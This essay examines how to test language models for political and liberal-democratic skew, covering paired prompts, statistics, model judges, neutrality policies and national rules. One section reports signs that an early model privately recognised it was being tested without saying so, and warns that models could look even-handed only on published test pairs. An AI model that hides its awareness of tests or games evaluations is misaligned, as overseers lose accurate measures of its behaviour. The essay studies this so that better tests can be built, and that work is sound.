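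Stray's definition can be read in more than one way. If 60 percent of each side approve of one answer, while 62 percent of one side and 90 percent of the other approve of a second, strict equality favors the first. But Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which favors the second. That reading seems better, since more people on each side approve of the second answer, although the side with 62 percent might still resent the gap.

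Stray illustrates the idea with three answers a small Llama model gave when asked whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. One says it isn't, one says it may be, and one gives arguments for both positions. He expects the third to do best, but nobody has surveyed the two sides about these answers. He thinks even the best possible answer to such a question might get only 20 percent approval from each side because of the hostile media effect.

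He rejects the simpler standard that a chatbot should never change anyone's mind. In an early 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues, talking with several models about politics made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Biden. This could be manipulation, but people might also have heard good arguments. A model trained to have no effect on votes would have to hide good arguments whenever they favored one candidate.

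The difficult part of Stray's proposal is deciding who counts as a side. He would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and he is unsure what a model should do about flat-earthers. For liberal-democratic values, this decision can determine the result. In the median country that Pew surveyed, 15 percent of people approved of military rule. If they count as a side, their approval of a model's answers matters as much as everybody else's; otherwise, the model can ignore them and still be neutral by this standard.

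### Separating preference from accuracy

Rozado and Tetlock's framework is an attempt to solve the problem that undermines paired prompts, which is that unequal answers may be accurate. It gives a model two scores. Viewpoint preference (VP) measures how much more positively the model describes one side's people, institutions and ideas. Epistemic integrity (EI) measures how well it handles evidence, including whether it recalls facts correctly, makes calibrated forecasts and can present opposing arguments without caricature. Their project page, Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, combines the scores into a measure of ideological bias:

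IB = VP × (1 − EI)

A model with a preference of 0.4 and an integrity of 0.9 has a bias of 0.04. If its integrity is 0.5, its bias is 0.20. The idea is that favoring one side is less suspicious in a model that is otherwise careful with evidence.

The two scores are more useful separately than multiplied together. By this formula, a perfectly accurate model has no bias even if it tells every user to vote for the same party, because an integrity score of 1 makes the second factor zero. That makes sense for factual disputes, but accuracy can't justify a preference on a question of value. A developer could also reduce a model's measured bias by improving its recall of non-political facts. And a model that is honest about everything except its home government would still score well, because integrity is averaged across subjects.

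The most promising part of the framework is the turnabout test. The tester gives the model two pieces of evidence that differ only in which side they support. Suppose a model is given a study that finds that democracy raised economic growth, then an otherwise identical study with the opposite result. If it praises the method of the first and criticizes the same method in the second, it is applying a double standard. The tester can detect this without knowing whether democracy raises growth.

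Rozado's update on the project reports results for thirty models. In one group of tasks, models judged material such as mathematical proofs, computer code and résumés, and the researchers varied the politics of the people who wrote it. The models modestly favored people on the left, and this preference was weaker in more capable models. In the other group, the evidence itself was political, such as research designs, indicators of how well countries were doing and descriptions of protesters' behavior. The lean to the left was larger in these tasks, and it was no smaller in more capable models. Telling models to be rigorous or to ignore political cues reduced the asymmetries but did not remove them.

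A turnabout test can also penalize reasonable judgments. If nineteen good studies point one way, a careful reader will be more suspicious of a twentieth that points the other way. So the tests are most convincing where earlier evidence is balanced, or where the question is only whether the study's method is sound.

### A test for liberal-democratic skew

The best features of these tests can be combined into a test that measures skew toward liberal-democratic values, which none of them was designed to do. Before seeing any answers, testers should write down the reference distribution or other standard they will use. Otherwise they can choose whichever standard makes the model look most or least skewed. The standard should depend on the kind of question.

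| Kind of question | Example | What a fair model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Did Venezuela's electoral council publish the 2024 results by polling station? | Give the same correct answer to everyone |
| Disputed empirical question | Does democracy raise economic growth? | Report the uncertainty, and judge studies on both sides by the same rules |
| Value question | Should courts be able to overrule an elected government? | Match the chosen reference distribution, or help both sides equally well |

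Next, the testers pair each request with one for the opposing view. The two should be equally polite and equally extreme. "Argue that newspapers should be free to criticize the government" is a poor match for "argue that the government should jail journalists", since many people who want some limits on the press would object to jail. "Argue that the government should be able to stop newspapers from criticizing it" is a closer match.

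The requests should also cover governments with different politics, because otherwise a left-right lean could be mistaken for a liberal-democratic one. For example, a president might close a hostile newspaper, and users might ask for opinion pieces about it. The scores below are invented and show the quality of each piece out of 10.

| Request | Socialist president | Nationalist president |
|---|---|---|
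| Condemn the closure | 8 | 8 |
| Defend the closure | 6 | 3 |

The model favors press freedom by 2 points under the socialist president and by 5 under the nationalist, for an average of 3.5. The 3-point difference is a partisan double standard, because the model defends a socialist's censorship better than a nationalist's. A test that used only nationalist presidents would have measured a liberal-democratic skew of 5 points.

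Test questions also need careful wording. Someone who answers yes to "Do you approve?" should answer no to "Do you oppose?", but language models often don't (Huang, 2026, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*). A model that answers yes to both may be biased toward the word "yes" or toward whichever option comes first. Reversing the question alone can't separate these explanations, so testers should also reverse the order of the options and replace "yes" and "no" with other labels in some versions. For tests in several languages, native speakers can write each request from a plain description of the situation, which is safer than translating an English original because a translator may have to choose between a loaded word and a mild one.

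Standard tests also partly measure how models adapt their answers to the apparent identity of the user, as Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) find in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. If a formal questionnaire sounds like the work of a left-leaning academic, a sycophantic model will give left-leaning answers. Testers can check for this by sending the same request from users with different stated politics and from users who state none.

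It also helps to vary what users want separately from what they believe. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) shows mathematically that this can reveal how far a model's advice responds to the facts, even though a tester can't change the facts. In their analysis, political distortion matters most when a person's preferences and beliefs conflict. A good test should therefore include users such as a supporter of the ruling party who suspects that it rigged the election.

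Every request then needs to be repeated many times. *Bias in the Mirror* (2024) notes that most earlier studies had repeated their experiments only a few times. If a model refuses a request 10 percent of the time, there is a 59 percent chance that five attempts will produce no refusals (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). But repeating one request a thousand times won't make up for having too few different requests, because it gives a precise result for only one wording.

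Finally, people from several countries and political camps should rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Raters can usually tell which side an answer supports, but they shouldn't also see the matching answer for the other side, because seeing both might tempt them to even out the scores. Some raters should be people who favor a strong leader or limits on the press, since a panel of only committed liberal democrats might find the case for independent courts better written just because they agree with it. Reporting each camp's ratings separately will show whether this has happened.

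### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the testers run 100 mirrored pairs. The raters judge that the liberal-democratic side got the better answer in 62 pairs and the other side in 28, with 10 ties. Under a standard of equal treatment, a fair model should give each side the better answer in about the same number of pairs.

A sign test checks whether the gap could be chance. It ignores ties and divides the difference between the wins by the square root of their total:

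z = (62 − 28)/√(62 + 28) = 34/9.49 ≈ 3.6

By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as statistically significant. If the model favored neither side, a gap this large would occur in only about 3 in 10,000 tests. So the model does treat the sides differently on requests like these.

This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 100 pairs are 20 topics with five wordings each, a model that favors one side in one wording will probably favor it in the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same topic, z falls to about 2.1, which is barely significant.

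Now suppose that fact-checkers examine every pair. In 30 of the 62 that the liberal-democratic side won, the request for the other side relied on a false claim, for example that a court had annulled an election when it hadn't. The model may have written a weaker answer because it wouldn't repeat the claim. The fact-checkers find no false claims in the other pairs. Without those 30 pairs, the result is 32 to 28:

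z = (32 − 28)/√(32 + 28) = 4/7.75 ≈ 0.5

The evidence of a skew has disappeared. But it would come back if someone else had decided which claims were false.

| Who labels claims as false | Pairs removed | Remaining wins, liberal-democratic side to other side | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 62 to 28 | 3.6 |
| A panel whose members from every camp must agree | 10 of the 62 | 52 to 28 | 2.7 |
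| Professional fact-checkers | 30 of the 62 | 32 to 28 | 0.5 |
| A government's information ministry | 12 of the 28 | 62 to 16 | 5.2 |

The result stops being significant when the 18th of the 62 pairs is removed, so a disagreement about a single claim could change the verdict. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF object to the FTC's proposal partly because it would let a government agency decide which outputs are accurate. Private fact-checkers have less power to punish, but their labels would affect the test just as much.

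Testers can't avoid this choice, but they can make it harder to abuse. The labelers should work from the requests alone, before the model has answered, so that they can't remove inconvenient results. They should also check every pair, including the ones the other side won. Suppose six of the other side's 28 wins also came from requests with false claims. Removing those as well would leave 32 to 22 and a z of 1.4, almost three times the z from removing pairs only from the 62. Publishing the labels would let critics substitute their own and recalculate the result.

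A z of 0.5 doesn't prove that the model is fair, either. The liberal-democratic side won 53 percent of the remaining 60 pairs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 41 to 66 percent. The true figure could easily be 60 percent, a noticeable skew. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a skew of that size, the testers would need nearly 200 pairs that aren't ties.

### Finding the cause

If a skew survives these checks, the next step is to change one possible cause at a time.

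Testers can find out how much a model relies on a source's reputation by attributing the same claim in turn to Reuters, China's Xinhua news agency, an unknown blogger and no one. Models tend to agree less with a statement when the prompt attributes it to a Chinese person, and the effect is particularly strong in DeepSeek's reasoning model.

Whether such a difference is a fault depends on what the model can check for itself. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) contrasts two positions, which it calls Platonic and Liberal. On the Platonic position, a model should judge arguments by their logic and evidence alone and ignore who made them. The Liberal position treats reasoning as a social activity and rejects the idea that anyone has a privileged position from which to certify correct reasoning. The Platonic rule works well for a mathematical proof, because a model can check every step, but badly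 for a report that soldiers fired on a crowd, because the reporter's record is some of the best evidence available. A good test would include both kinds of claim, since it is sensible to trust Reuters more than a blogger about the shooting, but not to trust a proof more because its author is Western rather than Chinese.

Web search is easier to isolate, because testers can switch it off. OpenAI left search out of its bias test, so its results may not apply to the answers people get about current events. When Anthropic asked Claude more than 600 questions about the American midterm elections, Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92 percent of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95 percent. If a skew appears only with search on, the retrieved pages are probably involved. Testers can then save those pages and give them to a different model. If the second model shows the same skew, the selection of pages is the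 likely cause. If it doesn't, the first model may be using balanced pages in an unbalanced way.

Testers with direct access to the model can switch off the system message in the same way, and Anthropic now reports its results with and without one.

Testers can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same text to continue, such as the first half of an editorial about a court ruling. If both continuations favor the court equally, the skew probably comes from pretraining. Researchers would have to change the training text to find out which text is responsible, as Waight and colleagues did when they added Chinese state media to Llama's training text.

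### When the judge is a language model

Human raters are too slow and expensive for 2.49 million answers, so most large tests use a language model as the judge. The judge may have been trained on the same text as the model it is grading. If both treat support for independent courts as the normal position, the judge may not flag an answer that takes it for granted. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models which seem neutral are neutral only relative to a shifted baseline, and warns about their use in analyzing the media. The Hoover Institution also reports that, in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's results, models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased.

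In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of individual even-handedness judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. Agreement this high can occur largely by chance when most pairs get the same label. If each judge calls 90 percent of pairs even-handed, two judges who assign labels at random will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement also doesn't mean the judges are right, since two models can make the same mistake. People from different political camps may disagree more often because they notice different faults.

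Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the judges disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer merely said that the issue was complex and people had different views. Claude marked such pairs as uneven because that answer hadn't done what the user asked. So Llama's score depends partly on whether the grading standard counts a polite evasion as help.

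Judges may also favor their own family of models. Anthropic tested this by giving Claude records of bad behavior, such as misleading answers, and telling it that either Claude or another company's model had produced them. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more lenient, by 0.1 points out of 10, when told the records came from Claude. An effect this small wouldn't explain Llama's low score, but it could matter when the leading models are a point or two apart. The experiment changed only the label, and a judge might also recognize and prefer its own style, so hiding the models' names doesn't fully solve the problem.

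The best safeguard is to have people rate a random sample of the same answers and compare their ratings with the judge's, separately for liberal-democratic answers and for other answers. A judge that is wrong equally often about both sides only adds noise, but one that overrates only liberal-democratic answers, say by half a point, will create a false skew. Testers can measure this difference on the sample and subtract it from the full results.

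### When a model recognizes the test

A model may behave differently on political tests if it has learned to recognize them. Anthropic used a tool that translates the numbers inside a model into ordinary language, and found signs that an early version of Mythos 5.1 recognized tests. In one long simulated conversation with a lonely user, the tool's output described the exchange as something for a grader to score, although nobody had mentioned grading. The possibility of a test appeared in the model's visible reasoning only much later, and only briefly.

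That conversation wasn't about politics, and the model behaved well in it. But the finding means testers can't rely on a model to mention that it suspects a test. Paired prompts are fairly easy to recognize, and Anthropic has published its whole set so that others can use it. Future models may therefore learn from text that contains the questions and explains what a good score requires, and they could become even-handed on those 1,350 pairs but not in general.

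If a model recognizes a bias test, it might carefully balance its answers, which would hide a skew. But if it notices only that an academic seems to be asking, it might move toward the academic's presumed views, as Törnberg and Schimmel's work suggests, and the test would then exaggerate the skew.

Testers can look for both effects by keeping some requests private and disguising them as ordinary work. They might ask for a speech about a court ruling in the middle of a long conversation about planning a conference, then make the matching request for the other side in a separate conversation days later. If the model treats the two sides equally in the published pairs but not in the disguised ones, the disguised results are the better guide to what users will get.

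## Whether models should be neutral about liberal democracy

Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-3.5, when asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, chose "never justified". In the World Values Survey, 91 percent of New Zealanders gave that answer, compared with only 23 percent of people in Tajikistan. The model is heavily skewed relative to Tajik opinion, and few people would want its developer to correct that. A test can show that a skew exists, but calling it a fault also requires assuming that the model *ought* to match the opinions it is compared with on this question.

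The same is true of free elections and a free press. Someone who accepts that models overrepresent liberal-democratic values could want developers to keep those values, match world opinion, adapt to each country or decline to take sides. The table applies these policies to two requests. In the first, a user asks for a moral judgment on whether husbands should control where their wives go. In the second, a user asks for help with their own speech, a flyer for a protest against a king.

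| Policy | Should husbands control their wives' movements? | A flyer against a king |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the commitment | No, because women have the same right to move freely | Write it |
| Match world opinion | Give each answer as often as the world's adults do, or report how they divide | Unclear, since surveys measure opinions and not who should get help |
| Adapt to each country | Follow the local majority or local law | Write it where the law allows |
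| Decline to take sides | Describe the laws and arguments without judging | Refuse all such requests, or help both sides |

### Keeping the commitment

People can argue freely about taxes, religion or the monarchy only if nobody jails them for it. A model that treats a ban on criticizing the king as just another opinion is being neutral about a policy that would end the argument. The American philosopher John Rawls thought a state should not promote any one religion or complete philosophy of life, but he didn't think it should be neutral about the constitution that lets people with different philosophies live together. A model could likewise favor none of Sweden's eight parties and still defend the right of all eight to campaign. It would write flyers for both the king's critics and his supporters, since free debate includes both.

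One danger is that a commitment to liberal democracy will expand to include partisan policies. Equal rights for women are a liberal-democratic value, but a developer might go on to treat paid parental leave or hiring quotas as part of equal rights. The model would then favor one side of the left-right divide, which the argument from free debate can't justify. Publishing a short list of the institutions the commitment covers, such as Dahl's six, would make this expansion easier to notice.

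A deeper objection is that a few companies, mostly in California, would be promoting one form of government to people everywhere. The companies can reply that they rely on international human rights rather than their own preferences. That reply works only if human rights are more than a Western preference.

### Is the Universal Declaration Western?

Johnson and colleagues note that critics accuse the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of privileging Western liberal values. The American Anthropological Association raised this concern before the Declaration was adopted, warning the drafters in 1947 against a document based only on the values of Western Europe and America. When the United Nations adopted the text in December 1948, 48 countries voted for it and none against. Six communist members, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained. The UN had 58 members in total, a figure Zhou and colleagues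 mistakenly give as the number of nations that supported the Declaration. Most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule and had no vote.

The drafting history of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights weakens the charge that it is a Western document. Peng Chun Chang of China argued against basing the rights on God or nature, so that people from other traditions could accept them. Hansa Mehta of India persuaded the drafters to replace "all men" with "all human beings". Charles Malik of Lebanon chaired the committee that debated the final text line by line. Saudi Arabia's delegate objected that the article on marriage followed Western standards, but Shaista Ikramullah of Pakistan defended it as a protection against child and forced marriage, so the disagreement was partly between two Muslim-majority countries. However, Chang had a doctorate from Columbia and Malik had one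 from Harvard, so their agreement is weak evidence of what most people in China or Lebanon thought.

The Indian economist Amartya Sen argues in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that a value is universal if "people anywhere may have reason to see it as valuable". He thinks this doesn't depend on where an idea originated or how popular it is, and points out that no value has everyone's consent. When Mahatma Gandhi called nonviolence a universal value, he meant that people had good reason to adopt it, not that they already had.

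Sen gives three reasons to value democracy:

- Taking part in political life is good in itself, and losing the chance is a serious deprivation.
- Elections and a free press give governments an incentive to respond to people's needs.
- Public discussion helps people to work out what their needs and values are.

Amartya Sen's best-known evidence that democracy gives governments an incentive to respond to people's needs is about famine. He says that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, whereas China's government kept disastrous policies in place for three years while nearly 30 million people died. Critics have since pointed to deadly food crises under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, though both were far smaller.

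Sen also rejects the claim that Asians traditionally value discipline over freedom. The Indian emperor Ashoka advocated tolerance in the third century BC, and Confucius advised those who serve a prince to tell him the truth even if it offends him. Western thinkers such as Plato and Aquinas also wrote in favor of discipline. Poor people care about political rights too. In the 1970s, Indian voters, who were among the poorest in the world, voted out a government that had suspended many of those rights.

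Sen's argument is a good answer to the charge that supporting democracy is parochial. It helps less when values conflict, because people anywhere may also have reason to value order, piety or family harmony, and his test doesn't rank these values. A developer who follows Sen can defend a model that supports free elections, but needs another argument for putting free speech above public order in a particular case.

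### Matching world opinion

The case for matching models to world opinion rests on equality. No company has the authority to choose values for everyone, so the fairest procedure is to give each adult's opinion equal weight. This procedure is itself democratic, and it would stop developers from mistaking their own circle's opinions for common sense.

The first problem is how a model would be neutral. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 30 percent of the world's adults thought husbands should control their wives' movements. A model could express that view in 30 percent of its conversations, but then each user would get an answer at random and nobody would see the proportions. Or it could report the 30 percent in every answer. That would be accurate and often useful, but it would tell users what people think without saying what is right, so in practice the model would be declining to take sides.

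If Sen's third reason is correct and people form their values partly through public discussion, a government that suppresses discussion helps shape its people's opinions. A model that matched those opinions would give the censor some influence over its answers, even if every survey respondent was sincere.

Whether a more representative model would be worse on human rights is an empirical question, and Zhou and colleagues tried to answer it. They gave World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen and BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages. For each model, they ranked countries by how closely people's answers resembled the model's, then compared this ranking with rankings on the five WEIRD properties. Their measure was Kendall's τ, which, when there are no ties, is

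τ = (C − D)/(C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs of countries that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.42 means the two rankings agree on 71 percent of pairs, and a τ of 0 means they agree on half, as they would by chance.

GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM then judged by majority vote whether each answer conflicted with the Universal Declaration or with regional charters. The majority verdict matched the human one on 91 percent of a sample of 150. The last column below uses the human rights declaration of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries.

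| Model | τ with being Western | τ with being democratic | Answers in conflict, Universal Declaration | Answers in conflict, ASEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely than GPT-4 to give answers that violated human rights. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, but it was also one of the judges. GPT-3.5 was the closest to WEIRD opinion overall, yet its rate was almost the same as Qwen's, and it had the highest rate when answers were judged against the ASEAN declaration. Because the study covers only five models and the gaps are small, it gives little support to the idea that moving away from Western opinion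 makes models much more likely to violate human rights in their answers.

Some answers were also wrongly counted as conflicts, because they say that something happens without endorsing it. For example, when asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in elections, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights.

One of the survey's statements, that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is all the time, is close to the question about wives, though milder than saying that he should control where she goes. The published example lists both GPT-3.5, the model closest to WEIRD opinion, and BLOOM, the furthest from it, as agreeing. Resembling Western publics evidently didn't prevent GPT-3.5 from giving this answer. A developer who cares about this would do better to train on the principle directly, as Zhou and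 colleagues suggest, though they expect this to resolve only part of the tension between representation and rights.

### Adapting to each country

Adapting to the user's country makes sense for many questions. The right way to address an elder, divide a restaurant bill or register a company differs between countries, and people reasonably resent software that assumes they live in America.

It works much less well when people within a country disagree. A model that followed the Tajik majority would tell a woman in Tajikistan that a husband is sometimes justified in beating his wife, although nearly a quarter of the people surveyed there said he never is, and she may well agree with them. Models that imitate a nationality also tend to exaggerate its majority view, as Durmus and colleagues found.

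It isn't always clear which country a model should adapt to. In the flyer example, Gemini cited Thai law to refuse a request from Australia, adapting to the king's country rather than the user's. Adapting to a country can also easily turn into obeying its government, because the government, unlike public opinion, can fine companies.

China's central government has made such obedience a legal duty. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services for the public in mainland China to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or that harms the nation's image. Research that doesn't lead to a public service is exempt. The Communist Party's official list of twelve core values includes democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law, so a model can comply while praising all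 four, but it can't use them to argue against the Party.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. This applies to the model's raw output, so a company can't comply just by having its website delete bad answers. Companies must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Models must refuse questions that obviously seek such content and answer all others, which should discourage companies from blocking every political subject as a precaution.

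The introduction to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of China's 2024 draft by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the draft mainly targets content the Chinese Communist Party objects to. This includes nonpolitical content such as pornography and bullying, as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. A separate draft standard for training data, also translated by CSET, lists violations of socialist core values as the first risk. China is therefore trying to shape pretraining, post-training and the final answer through its rules.

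### Declining to take sides

A newspaper that endorses a candidate is one voice among many, but a popular chatbot gives similar answers to a very large number of people, which is a good reason for it not to offer opinions. Some models already avoid doing so. In Brookings' political quizzes, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. When asked to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, nearly every chatbot gave both parties 50 or didn't respond.

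However, Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that taking no position favors whichever side is already stronger. If a chatbot refuses to write the flyer, the king can still spread his views through his ministries and broadcasters. They add that refusals could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. The same might be true of the wife who asks whether her husband may keep her at home. The argument is less convincing for party endorsements, because a voter who doesn't get one from a chatbot can easily find one elsewhere.

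Fisher and colleagues give several other reasons why complete neutrality is impossible. The ideal of neutrality favors some values, such as tolerance and civility, over others. Nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or predict an answer's consequences, so nobody can confirm that either is neutral. Because models choose words partly at random, a model that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a biased answer.

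They conclude that developers should still try to get closer to neutrality, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Raz didn't think that governments should be neutral about what makes a good life. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality and rate each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the control it gives users.

| Technique | What happens | What it lacks |
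|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model doesn't answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts instead | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers everyone in the same way | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches the user's own politics | Safety, fairness |
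| System transparency | The developer discloses the model's bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different biases | Safety, clarity |

Uniform neutrality gets the highest ratings. Fisher and colleagues write it as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that a model M gives nearly the same answer to a request x whether it has information K or L about the user. But this standard doesn't require the model to treat viewpoints equally, so a model that told every user to support the king would meet it.

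Reasonable pluralism is closer to what most people mean by declining to take sides, but like Stray's test of equal approval, it depends on which views count. A model that includes the view that a husband has a right to control his wife treats women's freedom as an open question, while a model that leaves it out takes a side.

The argument that nobody can verify neutrality is weaker, because testing a model with paired prompts doesn't require knowing the developer's intentions or the effects on society. Fisher and colleagues have shown that no model can be neutral about everything, but a model could still be nearly neutral between a country's political parties.

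A model can withhold its opinion on whether the king should go and still help both camps write flyers, without taking a side. Refusing everyone is at least consistent, but refusing mainly where criticism is illegal, the pattern the Oversight Board found, is neither neutral nor a defense of free debate.

It therefore seems more defensible for a model to commit to a few principles and decline to take sides on everything else than to follow any of the four policies alone. The model would say that wives may go where they like and that elections should be free, but it would help people on either side of most disputes and decline to say which party should win. Its support for those few principles would still be skewed relative to world opinion, and its developer should say so openly.

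### The American rule on neutrality

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), directs US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma. It describes DEI as including the distortion of facts about race or sex, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

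Brookings sees this as pressure to adopt conservative values under the name of neutrality. The wording supports that criticism, because the order names only one side's ideas. A model that explained the evidence for and against unconscious bias would be more neutral than one that avoided the concept. The Office of Management and Budget's purchasing guidance from December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), restated the principle without mentioning DEI. According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, then restored the reference to DEI. The GSA published a revised draft on June 17 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*,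 2026). According to a summary by PubKGroup, the revision still requires truthfulness and political neutrality, and gives the government rights to evaluate the models.

The guidance mostly requires documentation. Sellers must supply their acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for bias test results, such as those from paired prompts, and about any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. A seller that refuses to fix a violation can lose the contract and have to pay to remove the model. Hickok (2026) objects that companies can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, complains that most contractors use or integrate models that other companies control, so they can't guarantee neutrality.

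Neither the order nor the guidance says whether a model should support elections or a free press. But the order allows a developer to build in ideological judgments if users can readily find out about them. A company that publishes its commitment to free elections would therefore seem to comply.

The American and Chinese rules differ most in their reach. An American company can keep selling a model that fails the order's test to everyone except federal agencies, although the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement on accuracy would also put pressure on private sales. A Chinese company can't legally offer the public a model that rejects the core socialist values. The Chinese rule also states which values a model must uphold, while the American rule calls for models free of ideology and names one ideology to avoid.

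### Do skewed answers change minds?

All of this matters more because what chatbots say about politics influences people. Stanford HAI summarizes research in which AI-written messages changed people's attitudes on gun control and climate action, as well as their budget decisions. In one of these experiments, published by Jillian Fisher and colleagues in 2024, 299 Americans talked with a chatbot about unfamiliar political topics and how to divide a city's budget. The researchers had secretly made some of the chatbots liberal or conservative. Republicans and Democrats both tended to move toward the chatbot's position, even when it went against their own party.

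Larger experiments followed in December 2025. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The same week, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* on experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The most persuasive models packed their answers with factual claims, and methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

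The two larger experiments tested deliberate persuasion by chatbots, whereas most skewed answers just mention one consideration and leave out another. In a 2023 experiment closer to that situation, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant whose suggestions favored one side. The suggestions influenced what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterward, and most people didn't notice the slant.

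These results concern candidates, policies and technology, so they are only indirect evidence about liberal democracy. Nearly everyone already endorses free elections, so a chatbot has little room to increase support for them. It could more easily change people's beliefs about whether a particular election was free, especially in a country they know little about. The experiments are a good reason for models not to volunteer political opinions, but they don't justify refusing a request for the flyer, because the person asking has already formed an opinion of the king.
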